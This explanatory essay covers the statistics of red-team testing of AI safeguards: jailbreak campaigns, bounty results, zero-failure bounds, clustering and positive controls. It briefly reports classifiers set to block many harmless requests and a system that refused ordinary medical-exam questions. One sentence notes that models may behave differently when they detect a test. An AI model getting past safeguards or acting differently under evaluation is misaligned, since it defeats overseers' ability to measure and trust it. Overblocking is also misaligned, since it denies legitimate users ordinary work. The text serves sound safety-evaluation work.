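# What repeated red-team testing can establish about the reliability of AI safeguards

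## Safeguards, red-team tests and the claims made from them

A safeguard is any measure a company uses to keep a large AI model from producing certain things, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. Developers test safeguards with red-team campaigns, in which people or programs attack the system within set limits of time and access and record what it produces. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the home army and red pieces for the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the practice in the 1980s and 1990s, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

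A red-team campaign often ends with a statement such as "testers attacked the system thousands of times and none of them got through". How much this statement proves depends on what the testers attacked, what they counted as getting through, and which of several different claims the reader takes it to support.

### The parts of a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three types. System safeguards stop people with access to an AI system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop people who would misuse the system from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types working over time. Red-teamers mostly attack system safeguards, which are usually layered.

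The innermost layer is refusal training. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred, including refusals of harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, calls this the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems. An input classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the answer, and either can block the exchange. The same paper describes such monitors as standard for frontier models.

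A classifier's developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This hinders people doing legitimate work. It also makes test results harder to interpret, since a system that refused everything would withstand every red-team campaign.

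Account monitoring works more slowly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a layer behind trained refusals and classifiers, and describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Monitoring may come too late to stop the first harmful output, but it can cut off someone who needs several hundred attempts. Red-team campaigns tend to leave this layer out. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations largely cover model-level safeguards and do not address all of the access controls and post-release monitoring.

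Image generators have comparable filters, which check the prompt or the finished picture. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), covers several studies in which researchers got forbidden images past such filters, including one on Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator.

All these layers can change while the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company releases in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A red-team result therefore applies to a specific configuration of model, filters and settings, not to everything sold under a similar name. Outsiders may not know which layer they have encountered. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the system refused ordinary medical-exam questions,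 but the study could not determine from the outside whether the biology classifier that Anthropic had documented was responsible.

### From target list to scored result

The AI Security Institute recommends that a developer begin by stating what the safeguard must prevent and which attackers it is meant to stop. Testers can try to break a requirement such as "The safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", whereas "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" is a rule for users.

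Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a campaign in which the company gave independent testers ten forbidden queries as targets and let them use any technique. The testers had two months and could earn up to $15,000. The company counted only a universal jailbreak as success, which here meant a single way of prompting that drew detailed answers to all ten queries.

A person or a program then grades the outputs. For a later public demonstration of the system, Anthropic had a language model compare each output with an answer from an internal model without safeguards and decide whether the two shared enough detail for the output to count as harmful. A grader can flag harmless outputs or miss harmful ones, and each harmful output it misses counts as a success for the safeguard. The last step is scoring, and the score may be an attack success rate (the share of attempts that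 produced the prohibited output) or a plain yes or no.

Choices made in designing and running a red-team test can change the result reported from the same events. Under the ten-query rule, if a tester had drawn detailed answers to nine queries and failed on the last, the reported result would still have been "no universal jailbreak found". Definitions of the term also vary. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safety measures "across many topics", without specifying a number. Feffer and colleagues list planning questions whose answers would reveal most of these choices: which version of the model the testers face, whether their resources resemble a real adversary's, whether there is a time limit, what will count as success, and whether anyone else could reconstruct the exercise afterwards.

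### Four meanings of "reliable"

Suppose the campaign is over and the developer announces that the safeguard is reliable. That could mean at least four things.

It could mean that the safeguard rarely fails in ordinary use, across all the inputs that real users send. Anthropic made a claim of this kind when it said that a review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone circumventing its safeguards to generate dangerous content, according to a report by Eduard Kovacs in the trade publication SecurityWeek. The weakness of this claim is that most users never attack the safeguard. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack and every attack succeeds, the safeguard still fails in only one conversation in 100,000.

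A per-attack claim avoids this by counting only attacks and naming the attacker. OpenAI, for example, reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic makes a much narrower claim. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks that specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, defines a minimal standard that likewise covers a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. None of these gives a rate for an attacker who uses different attacks from the ones covered.

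Another claim is that a bypass takes at least a stated amount of time, money or skill to find. Anthropic says that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but gives no figure. A low success rate per attempt doesn't imply high effort if attempts are easy to make. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a script can send one per second, a success takes about 17 minutes on average. The effort needed to find a jailbreak also differs from the effort needed to use it once somebody else has found it. A jailbreak that took months to find takes the next person almost no effort if the finder posts it online. A draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic published with help from industry partners, scores the two separately, as "discoverability" (how easily an attacker can obtain the technique) and "ease of weaponization" (how little work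 remains after that).

The strongest claim is that no input will ever produce the prohibited output. Developers mostly do not claim this. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model and, for Fable 5, made the weaker statement that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak by the end of June 2026. Readers can easily mistake this result of the search so far for a property of the system.

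If the no-bypass claim were true, the other three would follow from it. Nothing follows in the other direction.

### One failure against any number of successes

A single failure refutes the no-bypass claim if others can reproduce it. In the case that Kovacs covered, a researcher offered examples of a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic answered that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. To settle such a dispute, both sides need a definition of the prohibited output agreed beforehand, a record of which version produced the text, and a rerun. A confirmed failure need not weaken the other claims much. A safeguard that fails once in many thousands of attacks may still have a low failure rate per attack, and the failure may have taken great effort to find.

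Repeated failed attacks do not prove that a safeguard is reliable, partly because there are too many possible prompts to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different prompts of twenty words. Most of them are gibberish, but an attacker can use gibberish, and real prompts can run to many pages. A red-team campaign can test only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and testers choose which ones to try based on what occurs to them.

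Chance is a second obstacle. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a prompt that fails today may succeed tomorrow. A perfect safeguard will always withstand 3,000 attempts, but a safeguard with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each attempt will also withstand them all about 97 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. A clean record of that length is therefore almost no help in telling the two apart. More attempts would eventually distinguish them, but any finite number of attempts can miss a failure rate that is low enough.

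### What "repeated" means, and an example

Suppose a text system's rules bar it from giving instructions for making a particular poison. The developer recruits 50 testers, who each make 60 attempts to get those instructions. The log shows 3,000 attempts and no recorded failure of the safeguard.

Those 3,000 attempts may not be 3,000 different tests, because the testers may have repeated prompts. If they sent 100 prompts 30 times each, they covered only 100 different prompts. Repeating a prompt is still informative because the model's answers vary randomly, so the repeats measure how often that prompt works. Attackers also retry prompts, and under the severity scoring that Anthropic proposes, a jailbreak that needs many retries rates as less dangerous than one that works on the first or second try.

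The testers may instead have written a new prompt each time. That tests a wider range of attacks, though perhaps not as wide as the number of prompts suggests, because people with the same briefing and deadline can have the same few ideas. Feffer and colleagues describe a campaign in which testers on a time limit kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

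The remaining sense of "repeated" is a fresh campaign by new people, who may bring ideas that the first group lacked. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's two-month bounty found a universal jailbreak, but a later week-long public demonstration with 339 participants produced one. The comparison is loose because Anthropic changed both the system and the questions in between. Counted by campaign, the poison log contains one repetition. Any bound on the failure rate calculated from the log will depend on whether the attempt, the tester or the campaign is treated as the independent trial.

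Developers report these kinds of repetition together, sometimes in a single sentence. OpenAI reports that it tested Astra with regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and with new rounds of automated red-teaming. A clean regression test shows that previously fixed vulnerabilities remain fixed in the new version, but only the new rounds could have found others.

### Indicator or guarantee

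Developers cite the hours testers have spent failing to break safeguards as evidence that the safeguards are robust. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and third-party organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the models without finding a universal jailbreak. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that the company put the external testers' time at over 1,000 hours. OpenAI bases its statement that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessors on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing.

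The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. In the article that followed, CSET argues that red-teaming indicates a model's potential to fail, but that people often treat the results as a guarantee. According to CSET, a red-teaming campaign can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and its results are a snapshot under specific conditions.

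Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They examined six red-teaming exercises, all from 2023 or earlier, and report that every one exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led to a decision to withhold the model, and the public saw specific examples from only three. They worry that red-teaming could become a mere stamp of approval, but they want it kept as one form of evaluation among several.

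The two sides hardly disagree about the no-bypass claim, since Anthropic itself concedes the point. They disagree about rates and effort. CSET holds that current red-teaming of language models yields no quantifiable results about risk. That seems too strong for a campaign with a fixed target, a known version and a full count of attempts, which can at least put a bound on the failure rate against attackers like those who took part. CSET's view seems about right when a report gives only the total hours of testing, which leaves out how many attempts the testers made, how different those attempts were, and whether the testers could have broken a system already known to be weak. To address that last gap, CSET proposes also giving the testers an unguarded version of the model, so that their results on the two can be compared.

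## What a run of failed attacks implies statistically

A long run of failed attacks makes a high failure rate implausible, but it cannot prove that a safeguard never fails. A safeguard that failed on one attempt in ten would almost certainly have failed at least once in 3,000 independent attempts. A short, standard calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run with no successful attacks. Deciding what to count as a trial is harder than doing the calculation and can affect the result far more.

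### The rule of three

In the poison example, 50 testers each made 60 attempts and none got the instructions. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that the chance it fails is 1 − p. If p is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on the next, then the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 percent confidence bound is the value of p that would produce so clean a run only 5 percent of the time:

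(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1 percent, or one success per 1,000 attempts.

This is the "rule of three", which J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the article's main example. A contrast agent long used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the new agent could still be much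 worse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the warning for surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They say the formula can be used for samples larger than 30.

The 95 percent means that, over many uses, this method will produce a bound that is too low at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this particular safeguard has a 95 percent chance of failing less than once in 1,000 attempts. That claim would require a prior, which describes what one believed about p before the test, and with zero failures the choice of prior greatly affects the result. When Winkler and colleagues assumed beforehand that the new contrast agent probably resembled the old one, they got a 95 percent limit of 0.11 percent from the same 167 patients, instead of 1.8 percent. Priors that statisticians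 regard as neutral gave limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent.

A developer could argue for an optimistic prior because a new safeguard resembles a well-tested predecessor. Critics who remember how the predecessor was broken would choose a more pessimistic one. The rule of three avoids this dispute because it uses no prior, and reliability engineers have conservative Bayesian methods that require only a partially specified prior.

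### When some attempts succeed

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the usual tool for results with some successes. Given k successes in n trials, its upper limit is the p at which k or fewer successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower limit is the p at which k or more would occur that rarely. A one-sided version puts the whole 5 percent at the upper end, and with k = 0 it becomes the equation above. The simpler interval taught in introductory courses, which is based on the normal distribution, has zero width when there are no successes. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in a journal of emergency medicine, points out that such approximations cannot be applied to a record without adverse events, and that studies of this kind commonly reported no interval.

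One success in the 3,000 poison attempts would raise the one-sided bound only from 0.10 to 0.16 percent, and two would raise it to 0.21 percent.

Kaur (2026) gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security company. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 held-out harmful prompts drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would encounter. Kaur notes that the model failed in about half of the samples for one flagged prompt.

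### Three readings of the poison log

Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and so do attempts by the same tester. A tester may fail 60 times because they lack a single idea that would let them succeed repeatedly. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimated rate. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

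In the poison log, each tester's 60 attempts form a cluster, so m is 60. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, and the 3,000 attempts carry about as much information as 435 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.7 percent, seven times the first bound.

That figure is only a rough approximation, because an effective sample size is based on variance, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no successes at all. Kaur recommends modelling the clustering directly with a beta-binomial model, in which each tester has a personal success rate drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and ρ sets how widely those rates differ. With the same 50 testers and the same correlation, the beta-binomial bound on the average rate is about 0.32 percent, less than half the design-effect figure. The design-effect figure is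 too high because much of the extra variance comes from a few testers who succeed many times, whereas the chance of seeing no successes depends on how many testers succeed at all. With either method, clustering raises the bound above 0.1 percent.

The third reading treats each tester as one trial, so it bounds a different quantity, the chance that a tester from the same pool gets the instructions at least once in 60 attempts. With no successes in fifty trials, the 95 percent upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 percent.

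The three readings conflict less than they seem to. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a tester with 60 attempts also has a 5.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The beta-binomial model gives the same figure. The bound per tester therefore holds however strongly one tester's attempts are correlated, as long as the testers are independent. Clustering affects only the conversion to a success rate per attempt, which is at most 0.1 percent if attempts are independent but could be as high as 5.8 percent if anyone who succeeds once succeeds every time.

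The developer cannot tell from a clean log which of these cases applies. Estimating ρ requires seeing whether successes cluster, and a log of 3,000 failures has none, so the developer has to use a value from campaigns in which some attacks worked. The three readings also don't account for similarity between testers. If all 50 worked from the same briefing and shared their notes, the log may amount to a single trial, for which the same equation gives a bound of 95 percent.

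### What a small rate means at scale

A safeguard with a bound of 0.1 percent on its failure rate can still be likely to fail at least once if it faces many attacks. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, since 1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63. To show with 95 percent confidence that 1,000 future attacks have at most a 5 percent chance of any success, a developer would need about 58,000 independent test attempts, all of which fail. The ratio of roughly 58 tests per future attack is the same for any number of future attacks.

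In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give each query its own failure probability and write the chance of at least one failure across n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If all the probabilities are equal, this is the same calculation as before.

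In practice, success rates differ widely between prompts, so it matters whether an attacker retries one prompt or keeps trying new ones. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1 percent. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and submits it 1,000 times has a 0.1 percent chance of success, because repeating a prompt doesn't change its result. An attacker who picks a new prompt at random each time has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

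An average success rate can also hide differences between requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a request with a 1 percent success rate per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If 100 requests all had that rate, an attacker who tried each one 392 times would get answers to about 98 of them. If 10 of the requests had a 10 percent rate and the other 90 never succeeded, the average would still be 1 percent, but the attacker would get answers to only 10.

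Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 chat models, which Meta released in 2023. They varied how randomly the models chose words and collected 49 responses to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. Many requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one, while others had become less likely to succeed, so the average stayed about the same. Reports of an attack success rate therefore need to include the number of tries allowed per request.

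Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how success grows with repetition when success rates vary. They reanalysed jailbreak attempts against 2024-era models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For each request, the chance of at least one success in k attempts followed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt, so the chance of failing every time shrank exponentially. For most models, the share of all requests still unbroken fell much more slowly. After many attempts, it fell roughly in proportion to k^(−b), where b is a positive constant that differed between models.

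The slowdown comes from requests with very low success rates, which are the only ones left once the easier ones have succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the k^(−b) pattern appears at large k when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions it appears only then. One small model, Llama 3 8B, departed from the pattern because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. The exact shape of the curve is still disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success over repeated attempts does not follow a clean power law.

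These results apply to the poison log, because testers can differ just as requests do. If an attacker from the same pool as the testers makes 6,000 attempts instead of 60, and the true rate is exactly at the bound, the chance of at least one success is 99.8 percent when attempts are independent. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, it is about 17 percent. If each person either always succeeds or never does, it stays at 5.8 percent. Clustering weakens the evidence from the log about the average attempt, but it makes persistence less useful to the attacker.

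A pass-or-fail log omits information that could narrow this range. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's probability of producing the harmful output, which can be measurable even when the sampled answers are refusals. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest ones in a larger set. They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of misuse cases.

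In tests of how dangerous the single worst query would be, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. The forecasts are based on the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so they are sensitive to the particular queries it happened to include. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. Most of the experiments used the model's internal probability for a specific harmful text, which outsiders often cannot see.

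### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound gives the range of failure rates that remain possible. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release may instead want to know how strongly the clean result favours the more optimistic of two views of the safeguard. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under each view.

Suppose that a weak safeguard fails on a share p of attempts and a strong one on half as many. The likelihood ratio of n failed attacks is

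[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

and multiplying the prior odds that the safeguard is weak by this number gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. With p at 1 in 1,000 and 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began at 50 percent that the safeguard was weak should end at 44 percent. With 3,000 independent attempts the ratio is 0.22 and the result is 18 percent. If p is 1 in 10,000, the same 3,000 attempts only bring the figure down to 46 percent. The rarer the failure, the less a clean run of a given length says about it.

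Solving the formula for n gives the number of independent failed attacks needed for a given shift. The table lists the sample sizes in Kaur's paper, which readers can check with a calculator.

| What the clean result achieves | Weak safeguard fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "weak" fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A weak safeguard would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
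| Odds of "weak" fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of "weak" fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row rearranges the rule of three, so n is about 3/p. The poison log has just enough attempts to meet this requirement for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, if those attempts are independent. The choice among the other rows depends on the stakes. The last row applies to a regulator who initially thinks the safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong, and who considers releasing a weak one 100 times as bad as delaying a strong one.

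Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the largest shift that a single result can produce within a testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 attempts and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even a result with no failures divides the odds by only about 1.65. Kaur concludes that for failures this rare, developers should stop building larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence. The budget of 100,000 is an assumption that automated attacks could easily exceed, since a script sending one prompt per second would use it up in 28 hours. However, the formula requires independent attempts, and 100,000 rephrasings of a few ideas are not independent.

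The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed contain at most 2,100 prompts each. That many prompts is enough for every row of the table at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but only for the first row at 1 in 1,000. Comparing two versions of a safeguard takes more data than judging one. A developer would need 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

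### A clean sheet against a single failure

Kaur also compares the evidence from a run with no failures with that from a run with one. With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a run with one failure multiplies the odds that the safeguard is weak by 1.54, while a run with none multiplies them by 0.77, so the run with one failure is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the suspected rate is about 0.13 percent, or 1 in 750, and at higher rates the run with no failures is stronger. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so for 3,000 attempts it is about 1 in 4,300.

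The paper emphasises this reversal, and its main example is that at a 1 percent rate, a run of 520 prompts without a failure carries 1.4 times the evidence of a run with one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results suggest that the safeguard is strong. At that rate, a weak safeguard should fail about five times in 520 attempts and a strong one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either and favours the strong safeguard. Kaur acknowledges that one failure starts to count in the safeguard's favour at twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27 percent here. A run without failures therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

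All these figures assume that a strong safeguard fails exactly half as often as a weak one. Kaur chose that ratio because safety reports most commonly claim a 50 percent reduction. A wider gap would not change the sample sizes much. If the strong safeguard failed a tenth as often, the numbers in the three rows on odds would fall by about 44 percent, and even a perfect safeguard would only halve them, so rare failures would still be impractical to test for. A narrower gap matters more, since a strong safeguard that failed only 10 percent less often would require five times as many attempts.

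The weight of a single failure is much more sensitive to this choice. When failures are very rare, one failure at most doubles the odds in the paper's main comparison, because the failure rates under the two hypotheses differ by a factor of two. If the rates differed by a factor of ten, one failure would multiply the odds by up to ten. If the rival hypothesis is that the safeguard cannot fail at all, a reproduced failure rules that out unless the grader was wrong.

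Comparing two possible failure rates also leaves out all the others. A clean run of 520 prompts barely distinguishes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, but it favours 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by a factor of more than 100. A developer who mainly worries that the safeguard might be badly broken can therefore learn a good deal from a modest test. In every case the conclusion covers only attacks like those in the test, so it applies to real use only if the attacks there are similar.

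### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Skilled attackers read each refusal and change their approach, so each attempt depends on the ones before it. Under Kaur's rule, an expert who makes 100 attempts this way has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person, or a different random seed if the attack is automated, and must carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting each attempt as a trial.

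One adaptive campaign can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks a weak safeguard and q₀ the chance that it breaks a strong one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, this is 0.1/0.9, so one failed campaign divides the odds of a weak safeguard by nine. A 50 percent probability that the safeguard is weak would fall to 10 percent. Getting the same shift from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

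If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, because the attackers break nearly everything they are given, the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is 0.1/0.15, and someone who started at 50 percent moves only to 40. Five such failures in a row would carry slightly less evidence than one failed campaign of the first kind. If both chances were 0.9, a failed campaign would carry no evidence. Kaur calls the difference between the two chances discrimination and argues that an attack success rate cannot capture it, because the rate measures how often a procedure succeeds but not how that would vary between weak and strong safeguards. The four values used here are illustrations, and no published campaign has supplied them.

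As a rule of thumb, a failed attack is good evidence that a safeguard is strong when the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak safeguard and probably not against a strong one. The second condition is not strictly necessary. If a campaign had a 99 percent chance of breaking a weak safeguard and an 85 percent chance of breaking a strong one, its failure would divide the odds that the safeguard is weak by 15, because a weak safeguard would survive 1 percent of the time and a strong one 15 percent. Unskilled testers are a bigger problem. If they would break a weak safeguard 10 percent of the time and a strong one 1 percent of the time, their failure reduces the odds by only about 9 percent, even though they are ten times as likely to succeed against the weak one.

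### Positive controls

To find q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a system known to be breakable that they attack in the same way as the real one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, made such a control for image classifiers and similar networks by slightly altering a defended network so that every input was certain to have a successful attack. Any attack that works properly must then succeed. When they applied this test to 13 published defences, the original evaluations of 11 failed it because their attacks were too weak to find a weakness that was certainly there. Stronger attacks, which did break the defences, passed the test.

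*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, recommends removing a system's defences and attacking what remains. If it still looks robust, something other than the defences is probably blocking the attack. Anyone who introduces a new attack should also try it on a deliberately insecure system, since it is easy to design an attack that never works.

CSET's proposal to give red-teamers an unguarded version of the model is a control of this kind. It would show that the model can produce the prohibited output and that the grader recognises it. But an unguarded model may answer anyone who simply asks, so this control would not show that the testers can get past a safeguard. Estimating q₁ for a safeguard requires a control whose safeguard has a known weakness, such as an older version with a documented jailbreak whose details the testers do not have.

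Testers must also attack the control more than once. If they run one campaign and it succeeds, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that q₁ is at least 0.05. Establishing that q₁ is at least 0.9 would take 29 independent campaigns, all successful. Few developers could afford that many with human experts, but automated attackers could run them. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

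The other chance, q₀, is even harder to measure, because measuring it requires a safeguard already known to be strong. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious reading, since a lower true value would only make a failed campaign stronger evidence. Setting q₀ to zero can overstate the evidence, because it gives the strongest possible reading, in which the likelihood ratio is 1 − q₁. A problem that is harder to solve is that some models may behave differently when they detect a test. If the real system does this and the control does not, the estimate of q₁ will be too high for the real system, and the failed campaign will look like stronger evidence than it is.

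## How reliability engineering tests whether a control works on demand

Engineers who assess emergency systems for nuclear plants and aircraft have interpreted failure-free test records for decades. They use the statistics described in the previous section and add rules about where the tests must come from and what to do after a failure. Much of this carries over to AI safeguards. The main obstacle is that the methods assume nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure.

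### Probability of failure on demand

A reactor's shutdown system is idle most of the time. It has to act only when another part of the plant drifts into a dangerous state, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the probability of failure on demand a suitable measure for systems of this kind. It is the chance that the system fails on a given demand. For a system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a failure rate per hour or per flight makes more sense.

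Like a shutdown system, an AI safeguard matters only when it has to act, and it has to act when someone tries to get a prohibited output. Each attempt is a demand, so a claim about how likely the safeguard is to fail against an attack is a claim about its probability of failure on demand.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each ten times as strict as the one before. The table gives the limits for systems needed about once a year or less often. The last column applies the zero-failure formula from the previous section at 99 percent confidence instead of 95. For level 3, the formula gives 4,603 tests without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is below 0.01.

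| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand must be below | Failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems. According to Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the target probability of failure on demand was 1 in 1,000 for the primary system, which runs on software, and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system, which is hardwired.

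GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which corresponds to a failure probability of 8.5 percent. That would fall within level 1 if the test requests were a random sample of real attacks. AI safeguards also face far more demands than protection systems do. A level 4 protection system that faces one demand a year should fail less than once in 10,000 years. A safeguard that just met the same limit would fail about once a day if it faced 10,000 attacks a day.

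### Drawing tests from the operational profile

The table assumes that testers draw demands at random from the operational profile, which describes the inputs the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that the probability of generating a test case must equal the probability of that case occurring in real operation. For a control program, one test case may be a set of changing sensor readings. Testers usually fix the number of demands in advance and require the system to handle all of them.

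Treating demands as independent is also easier to justify for a shutdown system than for a red-team campaign, because demands on a shutdown system are rare and the software and the plant can return to the same starting state between them.

A test result applies only to the operational profile used in the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

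Red-teamers look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure rather than sampling from an operational profile. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the resulting failure rate hard to interpret. The rate will probably be higher than in ordinary use, but it could still be lower than the rate against a real attacker who is more skilled or has more time.

### Where testing runs out

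Some safety requirements are far stricter than level 4. Regulators commonly require critical systems in civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so they do not consider the requirement unreasonable.

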